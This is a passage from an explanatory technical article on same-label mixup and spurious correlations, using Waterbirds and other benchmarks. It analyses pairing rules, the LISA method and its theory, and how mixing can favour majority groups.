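# Mixup within a label and its side effects on spurious correlations in imbalanced data

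## Groups, shortcuts and the rules for pairing examples

Mixup is a data augmentation technique for training classifiers. It combines two training examples by taking a weighted average of their inputs (pixel by pixel, for images) and of their labels, using the same weights for both. Same-label mixing only combines examples that share a label, so the label stays the same. Researchers have tried it as a remedy for spurious correlations, which arise when a feature goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A typical example is the scenery behind an animal. Blending two animals of the same kind in front of different scenery might make the scenery a less useful cue. But same-label mixing might do little, or do harm, if nearly all the animals of that kind have the same scenery behind them.

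A spurious attribute is a feature of the kind just described, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on one. A group is the set of all examples with the same combination of label and spurious attribute. Mixup researchers often call the attribute a "domain". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that separate research communities work on the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. These names include distributionally robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals).

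### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. The label is the type of bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The spurious attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds appear over land, so the four combinations of label and background form groups of very different sizes.

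| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Share of its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total of 4,795 and the smallest group's size of 56. The full breakdown comes from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), and a table in *ExMap* (2024) has the same four numbers. The usual link between bird and background holds in the majority groups (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) and fails in the minority groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land).

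The validation and test sets were built so that each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Even the combinations that are rare in training therefore have enough images for a stable estimate. The correlation between bird and background is absent at test time, although *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) describes it as reversed.

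Some Waterbirds labels are wrong. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script looks for species names anywhere in the text, even inside other words. It finds "tern" in "Western" and so labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. With whole-word matching, waterbirds make up 21.1% of the bird photographs instead of about 23%. This means that roughly one "waterbird" in twelve is a landbird, and the group of 56 probably includes a few. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) still treats Waterbirds as a standard benchmark for spurious correlations.

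### How a good average can hide a bad group

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It means choosing the parameters that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible, with no correction for groups. Because the loss is an average, each group counts in proportion to its size. Writing L for the average loss within a group, ERM on Waterbirds minimises

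0.730 L(landbirds on land) + 0.220 L(waterbirds on water) + 0.038 L(landbirds on water) + 0.012 L(waterbirds on land).

A classifier that uses only the background to predict the type of bird is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, but wrong on every image in the minority groups. The usual measure for exposing this is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group and is zero for this classifier.

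Real networks do better than that, though a wide gap remains. Sagawa and colleagues started with a pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained it on Waterbirds with ERM for 300 passes through the data. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, since the test set has different proportions. If the worst group is the waterbirds on land, getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

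That network had classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups. When ERM training was stopped after a single pass, before the network could fit every image, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, not far from that of the background-only classifier. So a network trained with ERM can do badly on small groups in two ways. It can misclassify their training images because they add so little to the average loss, or it can fit those images in a way that does not carry over to new ones.

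*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for the failure on new images. A network with enough parameters can reach zero training error in many ways. For example, it can use the background and memorise the exceptions by fitting their incidental details, or it can use the bird and memorise whichever birds are hard to tell apart. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the option that requires less memorisation, and on Waterbirds the background leaves only 240 exceptions. They tested the idea on 3,000 artificial examples, giving the minority groups extra weight, which ERM does not do. When majority groups made up 90% of the data and the spurious feature was far less noisy than the real one, large models did worse than small ones on the worst group. When all groups were equal in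 size, large models did better. Under plain ERM, worst-group results were poor at every model size.

A network can rely on the background and still do well on its training objective. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. For the same reason, Delzer and Bender point out, average accuracy on a validation set split off from the training data will not reveal the problem.

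### Class imbalance, group imbalance and correlation

People often describe Waterbirds as "imbalanced", and the word can mean several things. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give each its own definition. In simplified form:

- Class imbalance: one label is much more common than another, or p(y) ≫ p(y′). In the Waterbirds training set 77% of the birds are landbirds.
- Group imbalance within a class, which the authors call attribute imbalance: among examples with the same label, one value of the attribute is much more common than another, or p(a | y) ≫ p(a′ | y). Of the waterbirds, 95% are on water.
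- Spurious correlation: the attribute is much more common with a given label than it is in general, or p(a | y) ≫ p(a). Water is the background for 95% of waterbirds and 26% of all birds.

The full definitions also hold fixed the features that do determine the label, and they count a skew only if the test data lack it. Yang and colleagues find all three in Waterbirds. Invented training sets of 1,000 birds show how they come apart:

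| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance only | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Group imbalance only | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Correlation, equal classes | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |

With only class imbalance, one bird in five is a waterbird on either background, so the background doesn't help predict the label. With only group imbalance, half the birds on each background are waterbirds. A network might do badly on water scenes because it has few examples of them, but it has no shortcut to learn. Using the background helps a classifier only in the set with a correlation. Sampling waterbirds and landbirds equally often from the real Waterbirds dataset therefore corrects the 77/23 class split but not the correlation, since 95% of the waterbirds are still over water.

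Three other datasets come up repeatedly in work on mixup and shortcuts:

- CelebA: photographs of celebrities, with blond or not blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute.
- CivilComments: online comments, with toxic or not toxic as the label and eight demographic identities (Christian, Black, LGBTQ and so on) as the attributes.
- Colored MNIST: handwritten digits, with 0–4 against 5–9 as the label and red or green ink as the attribute, which matches the label for 80% of the training images.

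A correlation needs a skew inside only one of the classes, as CelebA shows. Its training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, but 71,629 dark-haired women and 66,874 dark-haired men. Women are 94% of the blond class and 52% of the dark-haired class, so almost all of the imbalance is on the blond side. Yao and colleagues list dark-haired women as a minority group because they contradict the link between women and blond hair, although they are the largest group in the dataset. "Minority" here refers to groups that contradict the correlation, which in Waterbirds are also the smaller groups.

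Papers disagree about whether CivilComments has a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues say it has class imbalance and attribute imbalance but no spurious correlation, while Yao and colleagues, and Teney and colleagues, describe the identities mentioned in its comments as spuriously associated with toxicity.

A correlation in the data also does not always become a shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the outcome depends on how strong the association is, how easily the model can learn the attribute and how easily it can learn the label. For example, a model that sees only shades of grey cannot exploit the correlation with colour in Colored MNIST. They compared 22 methods across several benchmarks and found that the one with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, a larger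 image dataset. Waterbirds did well on their tests of whether a benchmark measures what it should, so they see no reason to drop it, but a method's success there may not carry over to data with a weaker shortcut.

### The mixup formula

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed the standard version. From two randomly chosen training examples, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, it makes a new one:

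x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The labels are vectors, such as (1, 0) for a waterbird and (0, 1) for a landbird. With λ = 0.7, mixing a waterbird with a landbird produces an image that is 70% waterbird and 30% landbird, with the label (0.7, 0.3). Mixing two waterbirds gives the label (1, 0) for any λ, so same-label mixing does not change the label.

The training program draws a new λ at each step from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. As α approaches 0, nearly every λ falls close to 0 or 1, so the mixes become ordinary examples and the method turns into ERM. At α = 1, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and larger values of α concentrate them around one half. Zhang and colleagues used α between 0.1 and 0.4 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, because larger values made the network underfit. They used α = 1 on CIFAR-10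 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. The teams led by Yao and Teney both used α = 2, so their mixes tend to be closer to an even blend.

The mixing itself can happen in different places:

- Mixing pixels produces something like a double exposure, with two translucent birds over two translucent backgrounds.
- CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one image into the other and weights the labels by area. The patch may contain a good deal of background and no bird at all, or the reverse.
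- Manifold Mixup averages the network's internal representations of the two examples. This suits text, where averaging the words themselves makes no sense.

The kind of mixing affects the results. On CIFAR-10, with the same strength of regularisation throughout, Zhang and colleagues measured test errors of 5.53% for ERM, 4.24% for mixing at the input and 4.44% for mixing before the first block of layers. Mixing before the fourth block gave 5.95%, worse than no mixing. Yao and colleagues mixed pixels on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, but used CutMix on CelebA and Manifold Mixup on CivilComments, so a difference between their results on two of these datasets may be partly due to the kind of mixing as well as the data.

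### Which examples to pair

The mixup formula doesn't specify which two examples to combine. Methods that choose pairs by a rule on labels or groups are called selective mixup. Teney and colleagues write such a rule as a condition on the pair. They take one example from the training set, then pick its partner at random from all the examples that meet the condition.

Suppose the first example is a mallard in front of a forest, one of the 56 waterbirds on land, and λ = 0.7. The pairing rules that matter most for same-label mixing, and those researchers compare it with, give the following results.

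| Rule | Condition on the partner | Possible partners | Background of the mix | Label of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixup | None | All 4,795 images | 70% forest, 30% whatever the partner has | 70% waterbird and 30% landbird if the partner is a landbird, otherwise waterbird |
| Unrestricted same-label mixing | Same label | 1,113 waterbirds | 70% forest, 30% water in 95% of draws, otherwise all land | Waterbird |
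| Cross-group same-label mixing | Same label, different background | 1,057 waterbirds on water | 70% forest, 30% water | Waterbird |
| In-group mixing | Same label, same background | The other 55 waterbirds on land | All land | Waterbird |
| Across-label mixing, same attribute | Different label, same background | 3,498 landbirds on land | All land | 70% waterbird, 30% landbird |

Under standard mixup, the mallard's partner is a landbird on land 73% of the time, because most of the images show landbirds on land. The mixed image then shows a mallard and, for instance, a sparrow among trees, and its label is split between the two classes. Across-label mixing with the same attribute always pairs the mallard with a landbird on land. Both birds have land behind them, so the background doesn't indicate the proportions in the label, and the network has to get them from the birds.

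Cross-group same-label mixing combines images with the same bird type but different backgrounds. For example, the mallard in the forest might be blended with a gull over a lake, and the label would still be entirely waterbird. In-group mixing combines images that share both bird type and background, such as two waterbirds in forests. It can add variety to a small group but cannot introduce a background that the group lacks.

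Mixing any two examples that share a label is the oldest of the restricted pairing rules. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 5.23% with this rule, against 4.24% for standard mixup, which mixes across all classes, and 5.53% for ERM. With stronger regularisation, the rule did slightly worse than ERM. They measured average error on data with no deliberate shortcut, so the results have little bearing on worst-group accuracy.

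With only two backgrounds, requiring the partner to have a different background leaves one group to choose from. CivilComments has eight identities, so requiring a different identity leaves several groups, and the rule has to specify how to choose among them. The requirement applies only to the partner, and how often a mallard in a forest is drawn as the first example is decided separately. In their pseudocode, Yao and colleagues draw the first examples from the whole training set, but in their appendix they describe drawing a batch from every group, which would select the 56 waterbirds on land far more often.

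### The trouble with "intra-label"

Many authors call same-label mixing "intra-label" or "intra-class" mixup, but readers can't tell from the name which pairing rule they used. Yao and colleagues popularized the name with LISA, a method that switches at random between same-label and across-label mixing. They define intra-label mixing as mixing examples with the same label and different domains, which is cross-group same-label mixing. In their experiments on Camelyon17 (scans of lymph-node tissue), FMoW (satellite images) and RxRx1 (images of cells), however, "intra-label" means unrestricted same-label mixing. Labels and domains are only weakly associated in these three datasets, and Yao and colleagues dropped the domain condition because that worked best.

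Teney and colleagues also observe that "intra-label LISA" implies different domains in some earlier work but not in Wild-Time, a benchmark of data that changes over the years. They avoid the term and write out the condition instead, for example "same class/different domain". Anyone comparing results has to check the method section or the code to see which groups a partner can come from.

The two meanings hardly differ for the mallard in the forest, since 95% of waterbirds are over water. They differ a great deal for a gull over a lake, because cross-group mixing has to pair it with one of the 56 waterbirds on land, while unrestricted mixing pairs it with another bird over water about 95% of the time.

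## The argument that same-label mixing weakens a shortcut

The case for same-label mixing is easiest to follow with two waterbirds, a gull over a lake and a mallard in a forest. It has four steps:

1. The two images have the same label but different backgrounds.
2. Their mixture shows both backgrounds.
3. The mixture keeps the label "waterbird".
4. Mixtures of landbirds also show both backgrounds, so the background stops predicting the label and the network has to learn from the birds.

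Yao and colleagues give this argument for LISA, whose same-label mixtures have "both domains partially present".

Cross-group same-label mixing stops the background from predicting the label. Every mixture combines one image with a water background and one with a land background. Let w be the water image's share of the mixture, which is either λ or 1 − λ depending on which image comes first. The Beta(α, α) distribution is symmetric, so w has the same distribution for waterbirds and landbirds, however often each group supplies the first image. A classifier that answers "waterbird" whenever more than half the background is water is right on 95% of the original training images but on only 50% of the mixtures.

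This argument depends on the mixing weights being symmetric. *Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022) draws the weight from a uniform distribution for half of the training passes and from a skewed one, Beta(2, 5), for the other half, to emphasise minority examples. If minority images get more weight, mixtures of waterbirds contain more land than mixtures of landbirds do, so the background predicts the label again, but in the opposite direction.

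### When the partner has the same background

Step 1 often fails if the partner can come from any group with the same label. Two waterbirds picked at random from the Waterbirds training set are both over water 90.2% of the time, over different backgrounds 9.6% of the time, and both over land 0.3% of the time. The background classifier correctly labels all the mixtures with only water, half of those with both backgrounds, and none of those with only land. Its accuracy on the mixtures is therefore 95%, the same as on the original waterbirds.

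The same result holds for any split: if a share p of a label's images has the usual background, the classifier is right on p² + p(1 − p) = p of the mixtures. The background therefore still predicts the label as well as before, even though unrestricted same-label mixing blurs it in about a tenth of the waterbird images.

Pairing only images with different backgrounds solves this problem, but it needs attribute labels and some minority examples. If the first image in each pair comes from the whole training set, the 1,057 waterbirds on water share the 56 waterbirds on land as partners, so each partner appears in about 19 of their mixtures per pass. Giannone and colleagues point out that their method, which also mixes majority with minority examples of the same label, cannot work when attribute and label are perfectly correlated.

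Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can create missing combinations of label and background when mixing cannot. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, put cut-out birds on random backgrounds and trained an image encoder to give each bird the same representation on every background. They then trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images and got a worst-group accuracy above 90%. The method requires cut-outs, but 50 were enough to come close to the best result.

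### What happens when every image shows both backgrounds

λ determines how much of each background appears. Yao and colleagues draw it from Beta(2, 2), so both images have a weight of at least a quarter in about 69% of mixtures. In about 6%, one image has a weight of less than a tenth, so the mixture looks much like an ordinary photograph.

In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of showing both backgrounds without blending the birds. They pasted each bird from the Waterbirds dataset onto a background that combined land and water, trained a ResNet-50 on these images and tested it on unmodified ones.

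| Training images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Waterbirds | 29.75% |
| Group-balanced Waterbirds | 86.60% |
| Land and water added together | 89.88% |
| Half land, half water, side by side | 92.99% |

Halder and colleagues also estimated how much information the background gives about the label beyond what the bird gives. Adding the backgrounds together reduced the estimate by a factor of more than 1,700, although they warn that small changes in the data can greatly affect such estimates.

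So a network that trains on combined backgrounds can do well on single ones, as step 4 requires. But the baseline of 29.75% is far below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ordinary training, so the gain might be smaller over a stronger baseline. The experiment also doesn't test the main drawback of mixup, because the birds stayed sharp and whole.

### The group interpolation theorem

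Giannone and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the claim that a mixture shows both attributes. They assume that the representation h of an example splits into a "content" part, which depends on the label y, and a part that depends on the attribute c:

h = μ(y) f(c)

They also assume that f is linear. Mixing two examples with the same label but attributes c₁ and c₂ then gives

λ μ(y) f(c₁) + (1 − λ) μ(y) f(c₂) = μ(y) f(λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂).

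The right-hand side is the representation of an example with the same label and an attribute between c₁ and c₂. If water is 1, land is 0 and λ = 0.7, mixing a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land is equivalent to sampling a waterbird whose background is 70% water. As λ varies, the mixtures cover a continuous range of groups between the two original ones.

The proof consists of factoring out μ(y), so the result depends on the assumptions, including that all examples with the same label have the same content. A gull and a mallard can share a label but have different contents, μ₁ and μ₂, so there is no common factor to take out. Mixing their images then blends the birds along with the backgrounds.

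Giannone and colleagues also describe a version in which examples vary randomly around their group's mean. Mixing multiplies this variance by λ² + (1 − λ)², which is one half for an even blend. So even if the assumptions hold, the mixtures vary less than real examples from an in-between group would.

The factorisation describes raw pixels poorly. A bird hides whatever is behind it, and the birds in two photographs rarely cover the same area, so averaging the pixels lets one photograph's background show through the other's bird. The result does not resemble a real scene that is part water and part land, such as a marsh.

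The assumptions might hold better inside a network, after it has converted pixels into more abstract features. Giannone and colleagues compared several places to mix on Waterbirds, with uniformly distributed weights:

| Where the mixing happens | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 77.7% |
| An early layer | 80.1% |
| The output | 84.7% |
| A layer chosen at random | 87.8% |

This ordering fits the theory, but other settings matter about as much. Mixing pixels reached 87.6% with alternating weights and extra copies of minority examples.

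Zaazou and Thomas measured something close to the theorem's assumption. They computed each encoder's representations of an object alone, a background alone and the object pasted onto the background. Then they compared the representation of the combined image with the sum of the other two, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Over 300,000 combinations, the average similarity was 0.90–0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.79–0.82 for CLIP, two models trained to match images with captions. It was 0.63–0.75 for encoders trained on labelled images and 0.64–0.73 for encoders trained on images alone.

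Zaazou and Thomas did not test the ResNet-50 used in most Waterbirds experiments, but it is trained on labelled images, and the fit is looser for encoders trained that way. They also tested whether the two parts add up, whereas in the theorem they are multiplied. Mixing would interpolate the background in either case. However, a good fit does not make an encoder robust. CLIP without further training had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% on Waterbirds, and Zaazou and Thomas suggest that such errors may arise because the background remains so strongly encoded.

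### Wrong labels and lost features

Step 3 is true by construction, but it is useful only if the original labels are right. In the Waterbirds dataset, about one in twelve images labeled "waterbird" shows a landbird. If these errors are evenly spread, about 16% of waterbird mixtures contain at least one landbird.

Colored MNIST deliberately includes far more wrong labels. Yao and colleagues follow earlier work in flipping each label with probability 0.25. After this, both digits in a same-label pair belong to that class only 56% of the time, and just one does in another 38% of pairs. Even so, LISA, which uses same-label mixing for about half of its batches, reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.3%, close to the 75% that a model would score against these labels if it identified every digit correctly.

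Step 4 also assumes that the network can still learn the right features once the background is useless. But mixing blurs everything that differs between two images, including the species, pose and size of the birds. Research on other methods suggests this could be a problem. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied penalties on the weights of a linear model. Their model predicts an outcome from known causes, unknown causes and shortcuts, but it cannot distinguish the unknown causes from the shortcuts.

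They prove that penalising the squares of the weights shrinks a model's reliance on shortcuts but also on unknown causes. Penalising the weights' absolute values can increase reliance on a shortcut. In tests on artificial data, all the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. When it was correlated with unknown causes, only a penalty based on accurate estimates of each feature's causal effect worked. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut also made predictions worse.

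Unrestricted same-label mixing uses no information about which feature is the shortcut. Cross-group mixing uses attribute labels to ensure that the two bird images in every pair have different backgrounds. The birds themselves may also differ, so mixing can still blur useful features.

### How LISA works

LISA has two branches: cross-group same-label mixing, and across-label mixing of examples that share an attribute (the same-attribute branch). Each training step goes as follows:

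1. Draw a batch of examples and a weight λ from Beta(2, 2).
2. Choose the same-label branch with probability p_sel, and the same-attribute branch otherwise. The choice applies to the whole batch.
3. For each example, pick a random partner that meets the branch's condition.
4. Average the inputs and labels of each pair, and update the network on the mixtures alone.

The network therefore never trains on an unmixed image, except when λ happens to fall very close to 0 or 1.

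Yao and colleagues chose p_sel by cross-validation. They also measured how strongly the attribute is associated with the label in each dataset, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

| Dataset | Cramér's V | p_sel | Must the same-label partner have a different attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.8723 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Waterbirds | 0.8672 | 0.5 | Yes |
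| Colored MNIST | 0.6000 | 0.5 | Yes |
| MetaShift | 0.4932 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Amazon | 0.3377 | 1.0 | Yes |
| CelebA | 0.3073 | 0.5 | Yes |
| FMoW | 0.1114 | 1.0 | No |
| RxRx1 | 0.0067 | 1.0 | No |
| Camelyon17 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | No |

The LISA paper's rule of thumb is to use same-label mixing more when there are many domains or the spurious correlation is weak, and same-attribute mixing more when the correlation is strong. The table only partly fits this rule. CivilComments has the highest V, yet LISA uses only same-label mixing there. Yao and colleagues attribute this choice to the dataset's eight identities. The high V is also surprising, since Yang and colleagues find no spurious correlation in CivilComments.

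### Same-label mixing without the attribute condition

LISA uses unrestricted same-label mixing on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, where Cramér's V is far lower than on the other datasets. Yao and colleagues suggest that when Cramér's V is low, a wider choice of partners may help more than a guaranteed difference in domain.

These three are among the five datasets used to test LISA under domain shift, where the test examples come from hospitals, years, reviewers or settings absent from training. The other two are Amazon (product reviews) and MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings).

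| Dataset | Measure | ERM | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy at a new hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4% | 77.1 ± 6.5% |
| FMoW | Worst-group accuracy in later years | 32.3 ± 1.3% | 35.5 ± 0.7% |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy on new experimental batches | 29.9 ± 0.4% | 31.9 ± 0.8% |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8% | 54.7 ± 0.0% |
| MetaShift | Worst-group accuracy in a new setting | 52.1 ± 0.4% | 54.2 ± 0.7% |

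LISA had the highest score on all five datasets, ahead of eight other methods including ERM. Its largest gain, on Camelyon17, is also the least certain because results varied so much between runs. At the validation hospital, which was also absent from training, LISA scored lower than ERM (81.8% versus 84.9%).

On MetaShift, Yao and colleagues also varied how far the training photographs of dogs were from the test setting. LISA beat the best other method by 1.2 percentage points at the shortest distance and by 3.3 at the longest.

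The gains on Camelyon17 and RxRx1 are very unlikely to come from breaking a link between domain and label, because the two were barely linked in those datasets. Same-label mixing may help there simply as augmentation, by showing the network more varied images. These results are good evidence that unrestricted same-label mixing can be useful, but they provide little evidence about whether it weakens a shortcut.

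### The Gaussian model behind LISA

Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which each image is a list of p numerical features. The features in each group follow a normal distribution, with a different mean for each group but the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around the mean. Changing a landbird to a waterbird shifts the mean by Δ, whatever the background, so changing the background from land to water shifts the mean by the same amount, δ, for both kinds of bird.

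The best linear classifier then has the same slope, Σ⁻¹Δ, on land and on water. This is the invariant direction. ERM does not generally find it, because it compares all waterbirds with all landbirds, and these differ in background too. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that the two backgrounds are too, and that each minority group makes up a share q of the training set. The difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird is then

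Δ̃ = Δ + (1 − 4q)δ.

If q is one quarter, all four groups are the same size and the background term disappears. The theorem covers q below one quarter, where some of the background shift remains. If 5% of each class is in the minority group, q is 0.025 and 90% of the shift remains.

Under cross-group same-label mixing, both classes have the same average background, and the difference between them is just Δ. A small example shows the effect. Let one feature describe the bird and another the background, each with a variance of 1 and a shift of 2, and let 5% of each class be in the minority group. With unlimited data, the error rates are:

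| Training | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average over the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8% | 42% | 10% |
| Cross-group same-label mixing | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Mixing removes the gap between groups but raises the average error, because the background was useful for most of the training images. Yao and colleagues show that standard mixup produces the same classifier as ERM in this model. The same algebra applies to unrestricted same-label mixing, which shrinks the variation within each class but leaves the difference between the class averages at Δ̃, so it also produces ERM's classifier.

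### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 states that LISA has a lower worst-group error than both ERM and standard mixup, apart from a term for sampling error. The theorem has two main conditions besides q < ¼.

One condition is that the spurious correlation must be strong enough. Yao and colleagues measure this with ξ, the cosine of the angle between Δ and Δ̃, where angles and lengths take account of Σ. A smaller ξ means that the background pulls the apparent difference between the classes further away from the real one. The theorem requires

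ξ < min(‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖, ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖) − Cq,

where C is "some large enough constant". Substituting the formula for Δ̃ shows that this is more restrictive than it looks. It can hold only if δ points partly against Δ, which means that a water background would have to make a bird look slightly more like a landbird. If the two shifts are at right angles, as in the example above, the condition fails. Yet cross-group mixing finds exactly the invariant direction in that case. The condition is sufficient for the proof, but the benefit does not depend on it.

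The other condition concerns the mixing weights:

E[λ²] / max(var(λ), ¼) ≥ ‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖ ‖Δ‖.

With Beta(2, 2) weights the left side is 1.2, and no distribution of weights can raise it above 2. For the condition to hold with these weights when Δ and Δ̃ have the same length, that length can be at most about 0.77 standard deviations. At that length, the classes overlap so much that even the invariant classifier gets about 35% of examples wrong. In the example above the right side is 12.6, so the condition fails there too.

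The sampling error is of the order of (p log n)/n + p/(qn), where n is the number of training images, p is the number of features, and qn is the size of a minority group. The guarantee is therefore informative only when minority images far outnumber features. A ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 features and the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so the second term is about 37, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

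Yao and colleagues prove the result separately for each branch of LISA and conclude that it holds for any p_sel. A second theorem extends it, under similar conditions, to a new domain where the difference between the labels is still Δ. Neither theorem shows that LISA's worst-group error is low in absolute terms or compares LISA with group balancing. Both are about linear classifiers, so they support the reasoning behind LISA but don't guarantee its results with deep networks.

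### Measurements of invariance

If LISA weakens the shortcut, a network's output should contain less information about the background. Yao and colleagues tested this in two main ways, using the logits, the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities.

Domain predictability is how well a logistic regression can guess the domain from the logits. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit distributions of different domains for examples with the same label. It is zero when two distributions are identical. Lower values mean more invariance on both measures.

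| Measure | Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | Camelyon17 | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain predictability | ERM | 82.85% | 94.99% | 49.43% | 67.98% |
| | Standard mixup | 92.34% | 94.49% | 52.79% | 69.36% |
| | LISA | 58.42% | 90.28% | 45.15% | 66.01% |
| Divergence of logits | ERM | 6.286 | 1.888 | 1.536 | 1.205 |
| | Standard mixup | 4.737 | 2.912 | 0.790 | 1.171 |
| | LISA | 0.567 | 0.134 | 0.723 | 1.001 |

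Domain predictability is a poor measure for Waterbirds. ERM's score of 94.99% matches the share of training images in which bird and background agree, 4,555 out of 4,795. If the measurement used data with that composition, a network that recognised every bird and ignored every background would get the same score, because the bird alone predicts the background 95% of the time. LISA's lower score could partly reflect mistakes in recognising the birds.

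The divergence measure avoids this problem by comparing only examples with the same label. On Waterbirds, divergence was 1.888 with ERM, 0.134 with LISA and 2.912 with standard mixup. Yao and colleagues also measured divergence in the network's internal representations, where LISA reduced it by a smaller proportion, from 3.592 to 1.912. These representations apparently still encode the background, but the network's final decision relies on it less.

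It is hard to say how much of the drop in logit divergence is due to same-label mixing. On Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, where divergence fell most, LISA also used its same-attribute branch for about half of the batches. On Camelyon17, it used unrestricted same-label mixing, and standard mixup achieved most of the same reduction. Only the MetaShift figures come from cross-group same-label mixing alone, and they show a drop of just 17%, from 1.205 to 1.001.

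## How same-label mixing can favour the majority group

In about 90% of random pairs of waterbirds, both birds are over water, so unrestricted same-label mixing mostly makes more waterbirds over water. The few waterbirds on land are the training set's only evidence that a waterbird can appear without water behind it, and mixing nearly always blends them with a water scene. As a result, the network may train on fewer clear exceptions to the shortcut than it would without mixing.

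In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) similarly warn that naively applying standard mixup to a biased dataset will probably combine mostly "bias-aligned" examples, meaning those from majority groups, and so make the bias worse. They therefore propose a method that chooses pairs differently. Their warning is not about same-label mixing, but the pairs in same-label mixing also come mostly from the majority.

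### Counting the pairs

Suppose the majority group makes up a share p of the images with a given label and the minority group makes up the rest, q = 1 − p. Unrestricted same-label mixing picks the two images independently, so both come from the majority with probability p², one comes from each group with probability 2pq, and both come from the minority with probability q².

| Minority share of the label | Both majority | One of each | Both minority |
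|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 5% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |

With a 95/5 split, as in Waterbirds, mixing reduces the share of a label's examples that are free of the majority's background from 5% to 0.25%. The proportional drop is larger when the minority is rarer, because mixing multiplies this share by q, the minority's original share of the label.

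Ordinary training uses each of the 56 waterbirds on land once per pass through the data. With unrestricted same-label mixing, an average pass has about 1,004 waterbird mixtures with only water, 106 with both backgrounds and 3 with only land. For landbirds, it has about 3,323 mixtures with only land, 350 with both and 9 with only water, compared with 184 landbirds on water in the original data. With a batch size of 128, a typical batch in ordinary training contains one or two waterbirds on land. With mixing, only about one batch in thirteen contains a waterbird mixture with only land.

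### What "majority share" can mean

The table assumes a 95/5 split between the majority and minority groups. By one measure, mixing shrinks the minority group to a twentieth of its size, but other measures give different results.

| Measure | Original images | Mixtures | Formula for mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of the majority background | 95% | 95% | p |
| Examples with any majority background | 95% | 99.75% | 1 − q² |
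| Examples with only the minority background | 5% | 0.25% | q² |
| Examples with any minority background | 5% | 9.75% | 1 − p² |
| Examples with only the majority background | 95% | 90.25% | p² |

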